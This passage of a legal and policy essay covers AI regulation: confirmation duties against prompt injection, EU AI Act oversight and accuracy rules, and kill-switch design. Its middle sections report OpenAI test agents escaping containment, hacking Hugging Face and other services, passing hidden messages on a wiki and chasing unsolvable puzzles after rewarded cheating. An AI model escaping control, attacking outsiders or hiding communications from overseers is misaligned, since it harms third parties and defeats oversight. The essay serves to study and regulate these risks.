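Another duty would limit what an assistant may do without its user's confirmation. OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated offices suggest how much this can help, although the tests used ambiguous tasks and involved no attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when OpenAI gave it rules about when to ask for approval. GPT-6 Astra's rate was already lower and fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks did not fall.

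In those tests, the rules were instructions to the model, which an injected instruction might override. A payment screen outside the model is a stronger safeguard and, like the button on the hypothetical hob, is easy for an inspector to check.

But people stop reading approval requests when they nearly always say yes, as Tesla's drivers stopped watching the road when the car nearly always handled it. An attacker needs only one careless click, and a hijacked assistant may describe the action misleadingly in its request. Some harmful actions would never trigger a request. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the agent marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

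The number of confirmation requests therefore matters. Suppose each one takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. Twenty requests a day would cost about $400 a year, and one a week would cost about $3. If hijacked assistants cost the average user $10 a year and the weekly request prevented half of that, it would be justified under the Hand formula. Twenty a day would not be, even if they prevented the entire loss. A sensible rule would reserve confirmation for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as large payments or sending files to a new recipient. Ordinary software should issue the request and show the actual amount and recipient, not the model's description of them.

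### Holding a feature back

A regulator could also forbid a risky feature until it is safe enough. Developers already do a mild version of this. Anthropic, for example, first released its browser extension as a research preview and strengthened the safeguards before launching it more widely. Compliance is easy to check, because the regulator can see whether the feature is on sale. The rule also protects people who would never read a warning, and it might prevent a decade of break-ins like the one that followed SQL injection.

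The case against banning browser agents is that nobody knows what "safe enough" means for a risk that never reaches zero, and that waiting has real drawbacks. In Anthropic's browsing tests, the success rate of prompt injection attacks against the model alone fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. If a regulator had banned browser agents in December 2025 because the problem might never be solved, it would have needed a reason other than a complete fix to lift the ban seven months later. Developers would also have learned less about real attacks during the ban.

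The objection is weaker if the regulator holds back a combination of powers instead of a whole feature. Anthropic notes that injection is especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act for the user. David C recommends that a model reading someone's text should have no more authority than that person. Under this rule, an assistant could summarise a stranger's email but could not open the user's bank account while doing so. OpenAI's Atlas has a similar mode, in which the agent browses without being logged in to the user's accounts, but it is optional.

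A law could make that mode the default, which would fit the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement of secure default settings. This default would make assistants less convenient, since many useful tasks involve reading a message and acting on it. But the maker could restore each capability after adding a suitable check outside the model, and a regulator could inspect that check without deciding whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection.

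## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No outsider had hijacked the agents, as happens in prompt injection. The incident fits poorly with product law, because most of a manufacturer's duties begin when it places a product on the market, and the model behind most of the attack had never been on sale.

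### The breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on the test's puzzles looked for answers on other companies' systems. An internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

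According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped to the internet on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July. They ran code on dozens of servers, obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but it had to rebuild machines and replace login details. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had also got into one account at each of four other online services.

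Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eleven days after the agents reached the internet. The company connected the two events the next day, informed Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July. It published its full account on 26 August, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

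### Missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the security test but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, although the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The next day, the agents were using the internet again.

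OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier. It also found fault with its training, which had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and with the test, which included 198 puzzles, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Agents rarely gave up on a puzzle even when it looked impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the puzzles that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident.

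OpenAI's ordinary safeguards might have prevented the breach. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI had left its safeguards off because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. That is a good reason to turn off refusals, but OpenAI still had reason to monitor for agents outside their environment, since an agent that has left is no longer taking the test.

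### Other incidents

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to an October report in Fortune. In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government is planning tougher rules for AI.

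Anthropic also lost control of a test. Its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

In another case, OpenAI's agents spent two months passing messages to each other on a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or a regulator. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, which is also a problem with hijacked assistants.

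### The AI Act's exemption for testing

The EU AI Act's main requirements cover high-risk systems that companies sell or put into use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point (MLex, 2026). This exemption is sensible because developers cannot find out whether a model is dangerous without running it, and a university laboratory should not need a conformity assessment for every experiment.

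The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. Read literally, that definition does not cover what happened at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. One could still argue that OpenAI lost its protection when the agents got there. On the literal reading, a company that plans a careful field trial has more duties than one whose model gets out by accident. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are now debating whether to update the law.

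### Duties for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

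The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commission's list of systemic risks, which includes loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological incidents. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is very close to the usual meaning of a controllability failure.

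Developers who sign the Code therefore have to assess the risk of losing control, but whether they have to report an actual loss of control depends on its consequences. The Next Web reports a deadline of five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, gives a deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model escapes without any of these consequences, as in the German wiki case, no deadline clearly applies. OpenAI did file a report about that case, but the Commission would not say when.

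### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI was obliged to report it, but that the next developer in its position may not be.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is an obstacle to Bastians and Herbosch's argument. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, and it covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. Neither document is binding, but Bastians and Herbosch find this broader reading persuasive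 because incident reports exist to tell regulators about dangers they could not otherwise see. One of the guidelines' examples of a cybersecurity breach is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, so the term plausibly covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

They also argue that the duty to report covered an internal model that was never on the market, because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved too. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the agents had reached the internet but before they compromised Hugging Face. The Code covers breaches to which a model contributed even indirectly, so Sol's smaller part was enough to require a report. That report also had to describe the internal model, because it was the main attacker. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it owed no report.

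Developers may well take the narrower view. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal login details. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers think the Act does not apply at all, because its research exemption covers testing. Some lawyers instead read the Act more broadly than Bastians and Herbosch, and hold that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even if enforcement has to wait until launch. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) similarly warns that researchers whose work falls outside the exemptions must follow the same rules as companies like Google. The Act's preamble also supports a broad reading, since it states that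 models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But the preamble is not binding, and a rule about models intended for the market would still not cover a model the developer plans to keep in-house.

Bastians and Herbosch seem to have the best reading of the current text, but it produces an arbitrary rule, because Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same harm if Sol had not been involved. They suggest extending the duty to internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, and protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation does. That protection would increase reporting, though it could also let a careless company avoid a fine by reporting itself.

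### The AI Office's questions

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened in July.

On 9 October the European Commission convened its panel of scientific experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced that the AI Office had begun sending requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Constantin reports that one of the office's questions was whether the companies' models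 run in environments they cannot escape.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, although a spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

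People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Treating them this way would avoid the dispute over what a serious incident is. OpenAI had to assess the risk of losing control of the models it sold, and an assessment that left out what its agents did in May would have been incomplete. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model on the market, which is difficult because most of the evidence concerns a model that was not on the market.

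### American reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the Hugging Face breach qualified. Three of the four categories in these laws require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

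Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has grown, until someone investigates. A report is supposed to start that investigation, so requiring the answers first makes little sense. Even when a report is mandatory, it has to include little more than a date and a short description.

California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control. LawAI, a research institute, wants the law to list events that a developer can observe, such as a model evading its controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if they cause no harm. Under that standard, OpenAI would probably have had to file a report in late May, more than a month before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

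### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require some AI developers to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report certain incidents within 15 days. It would apply to companies that offer AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

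If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

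The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but their bill may not cover it. Under the bill, a loss of control counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but Congress would do better to say so explicitly in the bill. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may explain the gap.

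The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu had said earlier that month that Congress needed to pass it this year. Otherwise the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, along with the AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill on AI liability.

### Who pays for an escape

The AI LEAD Act would probably not have helped Hugging Face much either, because its strict liability depends on deployment, and OpenAI had not deployed its research model to anyone.

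A victim can already sue for negligence, which does not require a sale. OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June would be strong evidence that it could have foreseen trouble. Recovering the loss might be harder, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, and much of the cost of a computer break-in is staff time spent on repairs.

An older rule, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), seems to fit better. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir had burst into a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the owner liable without proof of carelessness, because anyone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes does so at their own risk. American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending it to advanced AI development. One objection is that courts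 usually reserve this rule for dangers that reasonable care cannot remove. OpenAI's account suggests that ordinary care would have greatly reduced the danger, since staff could have stopped the test on 27 June.

The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face could also have taken precautions. But it was not the cheapest cost avoider, because it would have had to find weaknesses that nobody knew about, while OpenAI only had to pause a test.

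### Specifying and checking a duty to stop

A duty to be able to stop a model sounds simple, but the Hugging Face case shows that an off switch is only part of it. The time it takes to stop an escaped model has three components:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

OpenAI took eleven days to notice the problem, but it began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, the same day its alarm went off. In June the monitoring had worked, but staff decided to let the test continue. A law that required only a working off switch would have changed nothing on either occasion, because the ability to shut down the tests was not the main problem.

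Carrying out the decision is the easiest component to check. An inspector can pick a running test at random, order the developer to stop it and time how long that takes. The standard could be as demanding as the one the US sets for its more dangerous rocket launches. These must have a system for ending the flight of a rocket that veers off course, with a design reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence. Proving that by trial alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, so rocket engineers rely heavily on tests of individual parts. An AI developer could complete 3,000 trials in ten months by stopping ten test runs a day.

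These drills could mislead if the switch depended on computers the agents could reach. By 19 July the agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The switch therefore has to work from outside the systems the agents can reach, for example by cutting off the computing power, and the inspector should check who and what has access to the switch. Stopping the model would not remove programs it had left on other people's machines. If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer cannot stop every copy.

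An inspector can also test whether a developer notices an escape, by having a harmless program imitate an escaping agent and timing the developer's response. The decision to stop a test is harder to regulate, because stopping costs money and most alerts are probably false. Suppose a day's pause costs $100,000 and an escape would cost outsiders $5 million on average. By the Hand formula, the developer should pause whenever the chance of an escape exceeds 2%. Staff responding to an alert in the middle of the night will rarely be able to estimate that chance. A rule could instead name a few events, such as unauthorised internet access, after which the test must stop until someone senior has reviewed it.

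The AI Kill Switch Act expressly requires the government to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. The officials who write the detailed rules should add drills to test whether the switch works before an emergency.

### Dangerous tests in other fields

Other safety regimes regulate products before they are sold. To test a new drug on people in the United States, a company needs an ethics board's approval and must send its plans to the FDA, which can stop the trial. If an unexpected reaction to the drug kills a patient or threatens their life, the company generally has seven days to report it. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and pilots must make the first test flights over open water or thinly populated areas.

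The trial rules protect patients who have consented to the risk, but Hugging Face had not consented. The aircraft rules protect bystanders, as an AI rule would have to, but they do it by keeping the aircraft far away from them. Physical distance does not protect people from a model that reaches the internet.

The nearest comparison may be the EU's rules for laboratories that work with genetically modified microbes. The rules protect outsiders through containment, and they apply whether or not anyone intends to sell the microbes. A laboratory must classify the risk of its work, use matching containment measures and notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for such work. Low-risk experiments can then go ahead without further notice, but the most dangerous work needs consent in advance. The laboratory must immediately report any significant accidental release that could endanger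 people or the environment, even if it has harmed nobody.

A similar regime for AI would approve the test environment rather than each test, because developers run tests constantly and waiting weeks for permission would discourage them from looking for dangers. The duty should also apply to training and other internal use of highly capable models, both because a developer could otherwise avoid it by testing less and because OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training.

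The comparison is limited because biologists know a good deal about how microbes spread and which barriers stop them, whereas OpenAI's agents got through a barrier by finding a flaw that nobody had known about. An inspector who approved an environment in January could not be sure that it would contain a more capable model in June. Approval would need to cover a stated level of capability and lapse when a developer trained a stronger model. Requiring approval would also slow research. OpenAI accepted some delay after the breach, when it tightened its test environment and acknowledged that the new controls would slow its own work.

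## The EU AI Act and its carve-out for machinery

The EU AI Act is the most comprehensive attempt so far to require that AI systems be reliable, robust and controllable before they can be sold. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, design for human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest and moved machinery, including factory robots, to a separate law.

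### A law built like the rules for lifts

The Act follows the EU's usual method for regulating goods such as lifts and toys. The law sets broad requirements, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write detailed standards, and the product undergoes a conformity assessment before sale. An outside examiner that carries out this assessment is called a notified body. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect the product and order the maker to correct or withdraw it.

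*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most EU product laws take their checks from a common set of eight procedures. The AI Act reuses those checks for AI inside regulated products so that companies don't need two separate assessments. Critics object that notified bodies are private firms hired by the companies they examine.

This method lets engineers revise the details without new legislation, but the broad requirement has to be clear from the start. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, note that companies and authorities should be able to assess compliance even where no standard exists. That is feasible for a lift, because everyone understands what it means for the car not to fall, but it is much harder to say when a learned system is accurate enough.

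### How a system becomes high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The second ground applies if the system is a product covered by one of the product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI that reads medical scans will often qualify.

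A robot arm that hands parts to workers on an assembly line might use two learned models. The first monitors a camera feed and slows the arm when somebody comes near, so its purpose is safety. The second keeps adjusting the arm's path to save time. Under the amended Act, software used only for optimisation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. If an ordinary circuit limits the arm's speed and force whatever path the second model sets, that model is probably not a safety component, which gives manufacturers a reason to choose this safer design.

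The condition about outside assessment is harder to defend. A product's own sectoral law determines whether it needs a notified body, and legislators may have written that law without considering AI. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the resulting classification does not properly account for risks specific to AI.

Annex III lists sensitive uses instead of products, including biometric identification, education, employment and critical infrastructure. A developer can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. For most of these uses, the developer does the conformity assessment itself, so a system that rejects job applicants will go on sale without any outside examination. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* shows that only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body,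 and even their developers can choose self-assessment if they apply harmonised standards in full.

Many of the AI systems that have caused trouble are in neither group. A general chatbot or browser assistant is usually not high-risk, though it may become so if a company offers it for use in hiring. Annex I has two sections. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU has to write corresponding duties into the sector's own rules. Machinery has now moved from Section A to Section B. Most of the same duties will still apply to the robot arm, but through the machinery law.

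### Managing risk

Developers must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires them to identify foreseeable risks, including from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". They should first remove a danger through design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information and training. Tesla's reliance on warnings would fit badly with that order.

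The Act does not define "acceptable". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes borrowing a British safety principle that requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have read this as requiring a company to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is stricter than the Hand formula. If a light barrier around the robot costs €1,200 and prevents €1,000 of expected injuries, a company may omit it under the Hand formula but would probably have to fit it under the British principle.

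Before sale, the developer must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Setting the threshold in advance prevents the developer from seeing a poor result and then calling it good enough. An inspector can check from dated records that the threshold was set before the test. But the developer normally chooses the threshold, and the law contains no figure for the inspector to compare it with.

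Engineers can calculate how often conventional robot controls will fail dangerously from the known failure rates of their parts. A commonly used safety level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers cannot do the same calculation for the model that detects people, because it may fail to recognise somebody in an unusual posture even when every part is working.

### What the human overseer must be able to do

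The duty of human oversight is the Act's main treatment of controllability. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may trust its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
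- intervene or stop it in a safe state.

The ability to stop the robot is the easiest to check. An inspector can press the button and measure how far the arm moves before it comes to rest. The inspector can also watch a trained operator try to recognise a fault. Awareness of overtrust is harder to check. A developer could put a paragraph about overtrust in the manual and claim to have complied, although knowing about it does not necessarily prevent it.

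*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem of enforcement and adds that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of overtrust. Deployers often determine the context. If a factory gives one operator twelve robots to watch, the operator can overtrust them even when the interface is good. The Act does give deployers duties, including assigning competent people to oversight, but a developer cannot judge before sale how busy those people will be.

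The rule for biometric identification is more specific. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. An inspector can check for two recorded decisions, but the second person adds less protection if both people tend to believe the machine.

AI agents fit these requirements badly. Suppose a recruitment agent reads applications, writes to candidates and books interviews, taking 600 actions an hour. If a person needs ten seconds to check each action, an hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes to review. The overseer can only sample the actions or read a summary, which the agent may have written. The overseer may also be unable to reverse the output, because the agent has already sent the rejection letters.

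Even a stop button is less clearly a safeguard for an AI agent than for a machine. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's personnel files may leave some of them lost or exposed to strangers. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face also suggests that a problem can take far longer to notice than to stop.

Article 14 is flexible enough to deal with some of this, since oversight must match the system's autonomy and the developer can build the measures into the product. A sensible interpretation would require an agent to ask before taking an irreversible step, and would require ordinary software to keep a record of what the agent does. But a developer could also read Article 14 as requiring little more than a dashboard and an off switch, and no test in the article clearly rules this out.

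### What counts as accurate and robust

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The consistency requirement comes closest to reliability and should stop a developer from relying on a model's best run.

Accuracy in the Act means how well a system does its intended task, not the statistic called accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well across the whole population by never detecting it.

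Safety software can produce the same illusion. Suppose the robot's camera makes 10,000 checks a day and somebody is within reach in 100 of them. The maker has two versions of the model:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed per day | 0.1 | 2 |
| Needless slowdowns per day | 99 | 9.9 |
| Share of checks that are correct | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Version B is more accurate in the statistical sense and more convenient for the factory, but it misses 20 times as many people.

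Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: what to measure, how to balance one measure against another, which data to test on, and where to set the passing score. Each choice affects who bears the risk. If the maker tests the robot only with people who are standing, the result is weak evidence of how it will perform around a worker who kneels to pick up a dropped bolt. The Act requires developers to justify their measures in the technical documentation and to report expected accuracy for relevant groups of people. These requirements let an inspector see the choices but do not determine what they should be.

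Developers must also state their systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. This may turn out to be one of the more useful duties, because a deployer or a competitor can test the stated figure, and it is easier to prove that the figure is false than that a system's level of accuracy is inappropriate.

The Act's robustness requirement is even vaguer. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions, some of which are visible in the wording. One paragraph of Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Taken literally, the second requirement has no end point, because a robot maker could always test in one more kind of light. The Act also classes resistance to attacks as cybersecurity,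 separate from resistance to accidental faults, whereas machine-learning researchers often call both robustness.

Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs distort the data it later learns from. For example, workers might keep away from a robot arm that moves too fast. The robot would then record fewer people nearby and could learn that it was safe to move even faster.

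A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of Article 15. This saves duplicate work, but the Cyber Resilience Act leaves unclear what a maker must do about prompt injection, so the question remains unresolved under Article 15 as well.

### After the sale

A developer must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how its system performs in use. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for these plans, but it now has until September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. This change suits developers with unusual products, but authorities will find it harder to compare different developers' records.

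Developers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if somebody has died. Whether an incident counts as serious depends mainly on harm, so if a robot swings through the space where a worker was standing a second earlier, its maker probably has nothing to report, however often this happens. American regulators learned of Waymo's school bus problem from incidents that injured nobody. A duty to report repeated near misses would be a useful addition, at least for systems that record them automatically.

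A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this applies when a change may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, or when the system's purpose changes. Changes that result from the system's learning are exempt if the developer determined them in advance, at the time of the first assessment, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

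The robot's maker could therefore declare that the arm will learn new paths but will never move faster than 250 millimetres per second near a person. The maker would need a new assessment to raise that limit, but not for learning within it. Change control plans for American medical devices are similar, but the FDA has to authorise them, whereas developers of most Annex III systems will approve their own plans.

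### Unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a set for the Act, including one on accuracy and robustness, provisionally numbered prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reported in 2026 that no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision had yet clarified what level of accuracy is appropriate.

They also doubt that the finished standard will resolve the question. It will probably specify how developers should select, measure and document accuracy, but let them decide what level is acceptable. Standards committees tend to avoid deciding how many injuries are tolerable, and no single error rate could suit both a robot and an exam-marking system. Separate technical reports on computer vision and language tasks are under way, but are unlikely to set acceptable levels of risk either.

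Such a standard would still be useful. If every maker had to use the same method to measure how often its robots fail to detect people, buyers could compare robots, and an authority could ask why one maker accepted ten times as many misses as another. But a maker that followed the standard would be presumed compliant even if it had chosen a poor threshold. Regulators will therefore need to set the threshold themselves for the most dangerous uses.

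### The Digital Omnibus

The delay in the standards was one of the main reasons for postponing the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also cites the late appointment of national authorities. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, a delay of 12 months. Requiring assessments would have made little sense when few bodies were ready to perform them. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished, unless legislators postpone them again.

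The Omnibus also clarifies that a developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell that version for years. It would also have a reason to avoid improvements large enough to end the exemption. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

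For products still in Section A of Annex I, the Commission may limit some of the Act's duties where a sector law already gives equivalent or better protection. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which systems and duties this covers. The change may not reduce the overall level of protection, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block it.

Machinery got a more complete exemption. Only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and they do not include the duties described above. Instead, the Commission must add to the machinery law requirements that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, post-market monitoring and incident reports. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

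### A learning robot under the machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It already contains requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", so the maker of the robot arm will have to meet those about 18 months before the additions based on the AI Act.

The maker must first assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past the arm to clear a jam, and hazards that could arise as the robot learns. It must then design the controls so that the robot cannot act beyond its defined task and movement space. The controls must also prevent the robot and its operators from changing settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the robot is learning. An engineer can meet much of this with fixed limits outside the learned model, which an inspector can test by trying to make the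 arm cross them.

The rules on operators are also more concrete than Article 14. Designers must reduce strain on operators by avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration, and where relevant the robot must communicate what it is about to do in a way operators understand. The machine normally needs an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, but the maker may not substitute it for other protection. A similar rule for cars would have made it difficult for Tesla to rely so heavily on drivers paying attention.

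An outside body has to examine the robot's learned safety system before the robot can be sold. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require this check, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour. If the robot passes, the maker signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and can sell the robot throughout the EU.

After sale, the robot must keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year and a log of safety software versions for five years. Authorities can request both to check compliance. One year may be too short for an injury claim, but these records would show which software version was running when an accident happened.

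One weak point in the Regulation is the phrase "self-evolving". A model that the maker freezes before sale can miss a kneeling worker just as one that keeps learning can, but because it no longer evolves, on a literal reading it might avoid the compulsory outside check. It could still fall into another category, devices that detect people, but makers of those can assess their own products if they apply suitable harmonised standards.

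The other weak point is the definition of a substantial modification. It covers a change that the maker did not plan and that creates or increases a risk, but only if the change requires new guards or protective devices that affect the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If a factory retrains the robot's camera model and it begins to miss more people, the proper remedy may be better training data, not a new guard, so the retraining might not count. The AI Act's test, based on whether a change affects compliance, suits software better, but that test is not on the list of AI Act rules that the Commission must copy.

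### One law for all AI or one for each industry

The dispute over machinery delayed the whole Omnibus. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected to agree in late April but could not settle their differences over Annex I.

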